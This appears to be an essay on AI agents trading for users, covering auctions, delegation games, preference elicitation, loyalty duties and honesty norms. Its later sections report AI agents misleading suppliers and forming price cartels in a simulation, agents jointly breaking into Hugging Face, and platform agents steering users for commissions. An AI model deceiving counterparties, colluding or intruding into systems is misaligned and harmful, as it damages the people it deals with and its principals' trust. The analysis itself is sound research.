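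Verified links between agents and users address false identities more directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials, which an issuer signs and others can check, and proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. Worldcoin scans people's irises for this purpose, while BrightID relies on their connections to people it has already verified. An agent could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that its user is a distinct person with enough money for a purchase, without revealing the user's name or total budget. If the auctioneer could link both bids to Ines in this way, it would treat them as one, and she would pay 8 dollars again.

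Shahidi and colleagues point out that a login alone isn't enough, because a person can log in and then start an agent, or open another account after a ban. Proof of personhood makes a replacement account much harder to get. It still can't stop people from selling or lending their credentials, and Ines could ask a friend to submit the second bid. For this reason, Yokoo and colleagues treat false names as a restricted form of collusion. Identity checks would turn a fraud that costs almost nothing into one that needs accomplices, who want a share and might talk. Verified links also help a victim find someone to hold responsible, though they don't settle who that should be. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm by an agent, including a faulty model, a malicious user and an attack by another agent.

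### Who gets the last one?

Existing protocols provide some of this infrastructure, and Aldridge sorts them by function. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. x402 handles payment, and ERC-8004 handles identity and ratings. None of them includes a rule for allocating a resource that several agents want. Unless the seller adds one, the fastest agent will usually get the resource, so agents will again compete on speed.

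Auctions let price decide who gets a product, which some sellers don't want. Aldridge has designed an alternative for cases such as a limited release of headphones. Ranking hundreds of products takes an agent too much work, so each agent reports how much its user cares about a few features, such as sound quality and battery life. Shahidi and colleagues are more optimistic and hope for complete rankings. Aldridge's program finds the combination of features on which the products differ most, sorts both products and agents by it, and matches them in order.

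Across 100 simulated markets with ten agents and ten products, 16 percent of agents did worse than they could expect from a random draw, compared with 50 percent when the products were assigned at random. But the method doesn't guarantee that agents report their users' tastes honestly. In one market, an agent that did worse than it could expect from a random draw could have gained by misreporting. If all the users want the same features, no assignment can beat the random draw for everyone, because somebody has to take the worst headphones. A VCG auction would at least compensate that person with a lower price. False names would be harmless in such an auction, since each user wants only one pair, but the best headphones would go to whoever could pay the most.

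## Making an agent represent its user's values

An auction that rewards honest bids helps Ines only if her agent knows what a server slot is worth to her. If the agent believes the slot is worth 10 dollars when it is worth 4, it will honestly bid too much, and no auction rule can correct that. Users can therefore do badly either because their agents don't pursue what they want, or because agents that faithfully serve their users still produce a bad outcome together.

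### Two cars and two roads

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) expresses this distinction mathematically. In a delegation game, the agents choose the actions, which determine one set of payoffs for the agents and another for their users. Control problems arise between a user and their agent, and cooperation problems arise among the agents.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. Each car gets a payoff of 6 from the motorway or 2 from the beachfront road. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. Suppose Ines rides in one car and Tom in the other. The cars' payoffs are as follows, with Ines's car first.

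| | Tom's car takes the motorway | Tom's car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines's car takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Ines's car takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Taking the motorway is each car's dominant strategy, so both take it and their payoffs total 6. If one car took the beach road, the total would be 8, and by taking turns each car could average 4. A total of 12 would require each car to have the motorway to itself. If the passengers' preferences match their cars' payoffs, the gap between 12 and 8 comes from the passengers' conflict of interest, which cooperation cannot remove. The gap between 8 and 6 comes from the cars' failure to cooperate.

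Now suppose Ines would rather see the sea. The beach road is worth 6 to her and the motorway 2, with the same congestion costs. She and Tom have no conflict, because each could have their favourite road to themselves, for a total of 12. But her car still acts as if she prefers the motorway, so both cars take it, and she gets −1 while Tom gets 3. The traffic jam happens because her car has her preferences wrong, though it looks like the result of two cars acting selfishly.

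Sourbut and colleagues measure four things on scales from 0 to 1. Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its user's. So that units don't matter, they shift each list of payoffs to an average of zero, scale both lists to the same length and measure the distance between them. In the version they use for their experiments, the result depends only on the correlation ρ (rho) between the two lists:

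**individual alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)**

Alignment is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. For Ines and her car, ρ is −0.41 and alignment is 0.16.

Individual capability is the share an agent achieves of the best result it could get, given the other agents' actions. Collective alignment measures how far the agents' preferences agree with their total welfare. Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible outcome. In the table, rational cars score 0 on collective capability if they always share the motorway, 1 if they always split up, and 0.5 if they split up every other day.

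Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when each agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own user, a game's only equilibrium can lose almost all the welfare at stake. For example, if two agents can each share a skill that is worth $5 to the receiver and costs the giver 5 cents to share, both withhold it to save their own users the 5 cents. Each user then misses a net gain of $4.95, which is 98 percent of the range between the worst and best results that user could have had.

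Nearly identical preferences aren't enough either. Suppose the two sellers in the traveller's dilemma described earlier can name any price from 2 to 100 dollars. Their earnings never differ by more than 4 dollars, so both much prefer high prices to low ones, but they still undercut each other until both name 2 dollars.

Even perfect individual alignment combined with perfect capability of both kinds guarantees only an outcome on the users' Pareto frontier. Suppose the agents maximise the sum of their own scores, and Ines's agent counts each dollar as ten points while Tom's counts it as one. Each agent ranks outcomes exactly as its user does, but together they would take 9 dollars from Tom to give Ines 1, because she gains 10 points and he loses 9.

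Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on randomly generated games, varying one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9. Users' welfare rose with each measure. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. The games used random payoffs and didn't model markets, so the results don't show which failure is most common in practice.

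The framework suggests how to look for the cause of a bad result. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate from a record of outcomes and payoffs. Capability is harder, because if agents always perform badly, the record doesn't show what better ones could have achieved. An observer has to see the agents act both alone and together. Paliskara and colleagues came close to such a test when they compared a single coordinator with separate agents and found that the separate agents produced worse group results in all four environments.

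### What an agent doesn't know about its user

Tom asks his AI agent for a flight under 200 dollars. He doesn't mention that he would pay 30 dollars more to avoid leaving at five in the morning, because it doesn't occur to him. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this problem to incomplete contracts. A user can't state a preference about every choice an agent may face, just as the parties to a contract can't provide for every event.

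An agent that misrepresents its user's values can do two kinds of harm. Even if prices stay the same, it buys the wrong things, as if the user had made a mistake. If many agents make such mistakes, prices also stop reflecting what people want. For example, if a million agents overrate one brand of coffee, its price rises and growers plant more of it, although nobody likes it better than before. People who do their own shopping also pay more for it.

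Agents' errors don't cause this second harm to prices if each user is a small part of the market and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge the value of a bag of coffee by a dollar, and each is equally likely to guess too high or too low. The average error is then about one cent. But if all of them run on the same model, and it overvalues the coffee by a dollar, the average error is a dollar. Many personal agents run on the same few models, so their errors seem unlikely to be independent. Even independent errors would still cause the first harm, because Tom still has his early flight when another agent mistakenly books someone else a late one.

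Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn about its user from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and described their reading tastes to Claude in a chat of about five minutes. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor. To check how well the agents represented their users, Anthropic asked the participants to rank ten books and compared their rankings with the agents'.

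Agents and their users ranked 61 percent of pairs of books the same way. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for tossing a coin. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is, but it still leaves room for many bad trades. Suppose Ines's and Tom's agents swap two books because each thinks its user will prefer the other book. If each is right 61 percent of the time, independently, both users gain in 37 percent of such swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48 percent, and both lose in 15 percent. All these swaps are Pareto improvements in the agents' game. Real swaps may do better than this, since agents are probably more reliable about strong tastes, such as Tom's hatred of vampires, which take little time to learn.

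The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the participants. But colleagues who are giving away books have few reasons to deceive each other, so missing information was likely to be the largest problem left. It could account for a much smaller share of the losses in a market with false advertising and cartels. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions. This is consistent with Project Deal's finding that telling agents to bargain hard had little effect.

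Searching more widely may not make up for an agent's poor knowledge of its user when many qualities matter, as they do in friendship or hiring. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which each person has a slightly inaccurate AI clone, and the clones can search an infinite population for the best match. With enough qualities to consider, people get better matches by meeting just two others in person, because the clones' small errors add up across the qualities and searching more candidates doesn't remove them. Wide search is more useful for choosing a flight, since only a handful of features matter to most people.

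### When an owner wants an unfaithful agent

An agent's mistakes can help its user. Suppose a lamp costs nothing to make and is worth 10 dollars to every buyer. A monopolist would charge 10. If every buyer's agent wrongly values the lamp at 7, the monopolist has to charge 7, and each user gains 3. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

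If a mistake can be useful, a user may want an agent that makes it on purpose. The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed this in 1987 for firms whose owners choose how to reward their managers. Suppose Ines and a rival sell identical translations that now cost them nothing. If their agents offer a total of Q translations a day, each sells for 12 − Q dollars. A faithful agent maximises its owner's profit. Ines can instead give her agent a bonus of s points for each translation it sells, in addition to the profit. If her agent offers x and the rival's offers y, her agent maximises

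x(12 − x − y) + sx,

which is highest at x = (12 + s − y)/2. The faithful rival does best with y = (12 − x)/2. Solving the two equations gives x = 4 + 2s/3 and y = 4 − s/3. Ines's real profit, without the bonus points, is highest at s = 3. If both owners choose bonuses, each expecting the other to do the same, the equilibrium bonus is 2.4.

| | Ines offers | Rival offers | Price | Ines's profit | Rival's profit | Buyers' gain |
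|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents faithful | 4 | 4 | $4.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $32.00 |
| Ines's agent gets a bonus of 3 | 6 | 3 | $3.00 | $18.00 | $9.00 | $40.50 |
| Both agents get a bonus of 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | $2.40 | $11.52 | $11.52 | $46.08 |

Ines earns more with an agent that puts too much weight on sales, because the rival's agent expects it to sell more and so sells less itself. But the rival's owner has the same reason to choose such an agent. If the only choices were a faithful agent and one with a bonus of 2.4, the second would be dominant, meaning each owner would do better with it whatever the other chose, and both would end up with 11.52 dollars instead of 16. The social dilemma is now between the owners rather than their agents. Buyers benefit, though, and total gains rise from 64 to 69.12 dollars.

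The trick works only if the rival's agent believes that Ines's agent gets the bonus. If Ines gives the bonus in secret, the rival still offers 4. Her agent then offers 5.5, the price falls to 2.50 dollars, and she earns 13.75 dollars, less than with a faithful agent. She would earn more by announcing the bonus and not giving it than by actually giving it. The rival would cut back to 3, and a faithful agent would offer 4.5 and earn 20.25 dollars. Rivals who realise this won't believe the announcement unless they can check it. Published code would let them check, so the same code that lets agents cooperate in a program equilibrium would also let owners commit to aggressive agents.

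Owners sometimes want agents that compete less aggressively than they would themselves. When sellers of similar but not identical products compete on price, an agent that is visibly reluctant to cut prices encourages its rival to charge more too. Both owners then gain, while buyers pay higher prices.

In bargaining, owners want an agent that is willing to walk away, an idea that Hadfield and Koh trace to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose Ines is selling Tom a desk that is worth 40 dollars to her and 100 to him. If their agents represent these values faithfully, know each other's limits and split the difference, the price is 70 dollars and each person gains 30. If Ines's agent visibly can't accept less than 80, the price rises to 90, so Ines gains 50 and Tom gains 10. Tom could do the same with an agent that can't pay more than 60. If both do this, there is no sale and neither gains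 anything.

If Tom has already committed, Ines does better with a faithful agent, since 10 dollars is more than nothing. But both may commit before seeing what the other has done. In the equilibrium where they act alike, each commits with a probability of 2/3, so both commit and the sale fails 44 percent of the time. People have always been able to hire a stubborn negotiator, but only from among the people available. Hadfield and Koh point out that users may be able to set an AI agent's preferences quite freely. They describe a preference selection game, where users first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain, and warn that it could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

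Developers may also profit by selling competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together, since an agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other people have. Hadfield and Koh call this "backdoor collusion". The firms would not have to contact each other.

When users can respond to each other's choice of agents, the agent that shares a user's interests is not always the one that serves them best. By the delegation-games measure, the agent with a bonus has lower individual alignment than the faithful one, yet Ines would choose it and profit from it. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately set these responses aside.

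### Asking the user

An agent may serve its user badly only because it doesn't know enough about what the user wants. This is the most innocent kind of failure, and better elicitation (finding out what the user wants) addresses it. Project Swap is good evidence that this failure occurs. It doesn't show how much asking more questions would help, although a five-minute chat leaves obvious room for more.

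An agent can also check with its user before it acts. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake times the harm it would do exceeds the burden of the interruption. Suppose Tom values the attention a question takes at 50 cents and the enjoyment he loses on a book he dislikes at 4 dollars. His agent should ask if it has more than a 12.5 percent chance of being wrong, so at 39 percent it should certainly ask. But an agent that asked about everything would leave Tom doing most of the work himself.

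The harder problem is that the answer may come from the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, for a statistical evaluation of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), each analyst faced five decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. A random draw determined which option the agent favoured, and the analysts didn't know this.

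The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. That option was picked at random, so without any influence it would have matched their choices about half the time. Yet about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as reflecting their own ideas more than the AI's. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and people may be warier when an agent is spending their own money. But these were experts deciding in their own field. If an agent tells Ines which insurance it recommends and asks whether she agrees, her "yes" is weak evidence that it understood her. Asking her first what she cares about should help, though the trial didn't test that.

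Competition could push developers to build agents that ask their users fewer questions. As Shahidi and colleagues put it, users trade off the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Users notice the saved effort on the first day, but slightly wrong purchases are hard to spot. An agent that stops to ask may also lose the last ticket to a faster one. Users who keep the same personal agent for years have an advantage, because it can remember their earlier answers and ask less without having less information about them. However, such an agent also has more to reveal to a clever negotiator, and users who can't take its memory elsewhere may stay with a provider that serves them badly.

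### Loyalty and ownership

Questions don't help if the agent's provider earns money when the agent is disloyal. Suppose a platform's agent books a hotel for Tom. The platform earns a commission of 15 dollars at one hotel and 5 dollars at another, but the second is worth 8 dollars more to Tom. The platform earns 10 dollars more by sending him to the first.

Lawyers, trustees and many others who act for clients owe them a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the client's interests before their own and forbids secret commissions. Applying this duty to the providers of personal agents would address this conflict of interest directly. It wouldn't help when an agent simply doesn't know Tom's tastes. Nor would it solve a social dilemma between users, since an agent with a strict duty to get Ines the most it can has to withhold its skill in a one-off exchange. The duty would also have to let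 owners deliberately choose agents whose goals differ from their own. Otherwise, the seller with the aggressive agent could sue over a strategy she had chosen herself.

Enforcement is the weak point because each user loses little. Tom won't sue over 8 dollars, so someone would have to bring a case on behalf of many users. If a court or regulator catches one steered booking in twenty, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 200 dollars to outweigh a gain of 10 dollars per booking. A rule against undisclosed commissions would be easier to enforce than a general duty, because payments leave records and an agent's reasons for recommending a hotel may not.

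It is also unclear who should be responsible when an agent harms someone. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule under which every agent that makes a contract must be registered to an identified person or company who is legally responsible for all its actions. But legal systems seldom hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent, and someone who hires a human agent is usually liable only for acts within that agent's authority. If Ines tells her agent to make some money, the limits of its authority are unclear. The alternative is to make agents legal persons, like corporations, which others could sue directly. An agent would then need assets that a court could seize, or a victim could win the case and receive no compensation.

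The case for loyalty duties rests on an analogy with human professions rather than on experiments with AI agents. These duties have a great advantage over voluntary promises because they bind all providers, so a disloyal one can't use its extra income to undercut the rest. Providers would instead compete by finding ways around the duty, for example by burying the user's consent to commissions in the terms of service.

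*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that people should have "agent advocates" that they control, instead of agents run by the platform companies that already dominate search, shopping and communication. This requires open technical standards, capable models and computing that the platforms don't own, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out other agents.

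An advocate has no reason to steer Tom to the wrong hotel. The analysts' trial gives indirect evidence that this matters, because an option that the agent favoured by chance usually won. Whoever sets an agent's preferences therefore has considerable influence, and a platform would set them deliberately. But an advocate can misunderstand its user just as a platform's agent can. It also doesn't make conflicts between users milder, since the restaurant bookings that leave a whole town without a table come from perfectly loyal agents.

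Competition may well drive out advocates unless they are protected. Suppose the platform's agent is free but its steering costs a user 8 dollars per booking, while an advocate costs 10 dollars a month. Someone who makes one booking a month is better off accepting the steering. Someone who makes three would save 14 dollars a month with the advocate, but has no reason to switch unless they know that the free agent is costing them money. The participants in Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker model represented them, even though no company had an interest in hiding it. Platforms can also favour their own agents, so whether advocates survive depends a lot on whether regulators force platforms to open up.

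### Honesty towards the other side

An agent can be loyal to its user without being ruthless towards everyone else. Developers can set limits on ruthlessness, and some publish them. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should treat the other party in a negotiation honestly and considerately, but not represent that party's interests. In the sale of the desk, Ines's agent could keep quiet about her minimum of 40 dollars, but it couldn't falsely claim that another buyer had offered 90.

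Such a rule is meant to protect people other than the agent and its user. It doesn't require the agent to give up any of the surplus, and two honest agents may still both withhold their skills. Its main benefit is that agents can rely on each other's statements. If Tom's agent can trust a description of the desk, it doesn't need to inspect the desk or lower its offer to allow for possible lies.

Models may not follow their published rules. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, and several earlier Claude models formed price cartels. Those models had instructions to make as much money as possible, and they might behave differently with real suppliers. But a small business could easily give its agent the same instruction.

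Competition can weaken or support a developer's rule against lying. A seller who wants an agent that lies can choose a developer with looser rules or retrain a model whose weights anyone can download. But buyers will pay more to an agent they know is honest, as they would for a used car they know is good. Dishonest agents will claim to follow the strictest rules, so buyers need proof. The rule can survive if buyers can verify which model they are dealing with and that model reliably follows the rule.

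### Kindness, but to whom?

Training could also make agents care about other parties' welfare. Two agents that give enough weight to the welfare of each other's users cooperate without a contract, as in the swap of a translation for an insurance comparison. But this prosocial training loosens control over the agent, because it no longer pursues only its user's payoff.

An agent's effect on a market depends on whose welfare it counts. In the market for translations with a price of 12 − Q, suppose both sellers' agents give the rival owner's profit the same weight as their own owner's. Each then offers 3 translations instead of 4, as it would in a cartel. The price rises from 4 to 6 dollars and each seller earns 18 dollars instead of 16, but the buyers' gain falls from 32 to 18. If the agents gave the buyers' gain equal weight too, they would offer 12 translations in total at a price of zero,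 and neither seller would earn anything. A workable agent needs a weighting somewhere in between, and it isn't obvious who should choose it.

Current models show signs of concern for others, including other AI models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied five models in seven settings where they interact with other models. It looked for welfare regard, a disposition to consider for its own sake how one's actions might benefit or harm another. Claude Opus 4.8 generally ranked first and Kimi K3 second. For instance, Opus 4.8 offered support most often when a subordinate agent expressed distress. It also led in building protections, such as a way to leave an interaction, into the experiments it designed on other models.

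Cassel and colleagues measured behaviour that looks like regard, but they note that its cause is hard to establish. They also studied existing dispositions and did not test whether training can instil them. For trade, the more important limitation is that pleasing another agent is different from helping its user. If Ines's agent makes a concession that pleases Tom's agent, it costs Ines money and may do nothing for Tom.

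Opus 4.8 helped more when the other model expressed more distress and when it gave up less by helping. An unscrupulous trader could exploit this by having its agent plead. Generosity has already left some users worse off in experiments. For example, one Claude model did worse with contracts than it would have if nobody had contributed to the common pot. Regard for other agents also makes it easier for agents with bad aims to cooperate. Cassel and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though it is unclear whether regard for one another played any part.

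Training one agent at a time may miss effects that arise when many agents interact. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents could add up to unwanted results for the whole system. Agents already work well with other agents they can treat as tools, which take a request and return a result. They do less well with lasting peers that have their own goals, such as other users' agents.

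Agents that are kind to everyone do poorly under competition, as the decline of the sharers showed, but agents whose kindness depends on the partner can do better. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed more regard for copies from their own model family than for other models. Suppose 60 percent of users have agents from one family, which share skills only with each other, and everyone else's agents always withhold. With b = 2 and c = 1, users of the first family gain 0.6 per exchange on average and the others gain nothing. If the remaining 40 percent adopt a second family with the same habit, they gain 0.4. Users of the larger family still gain more, so the others have a reason to switch to it. Two strangers' chances of a fair exchange also depend on whether they bought their agents from the same company.
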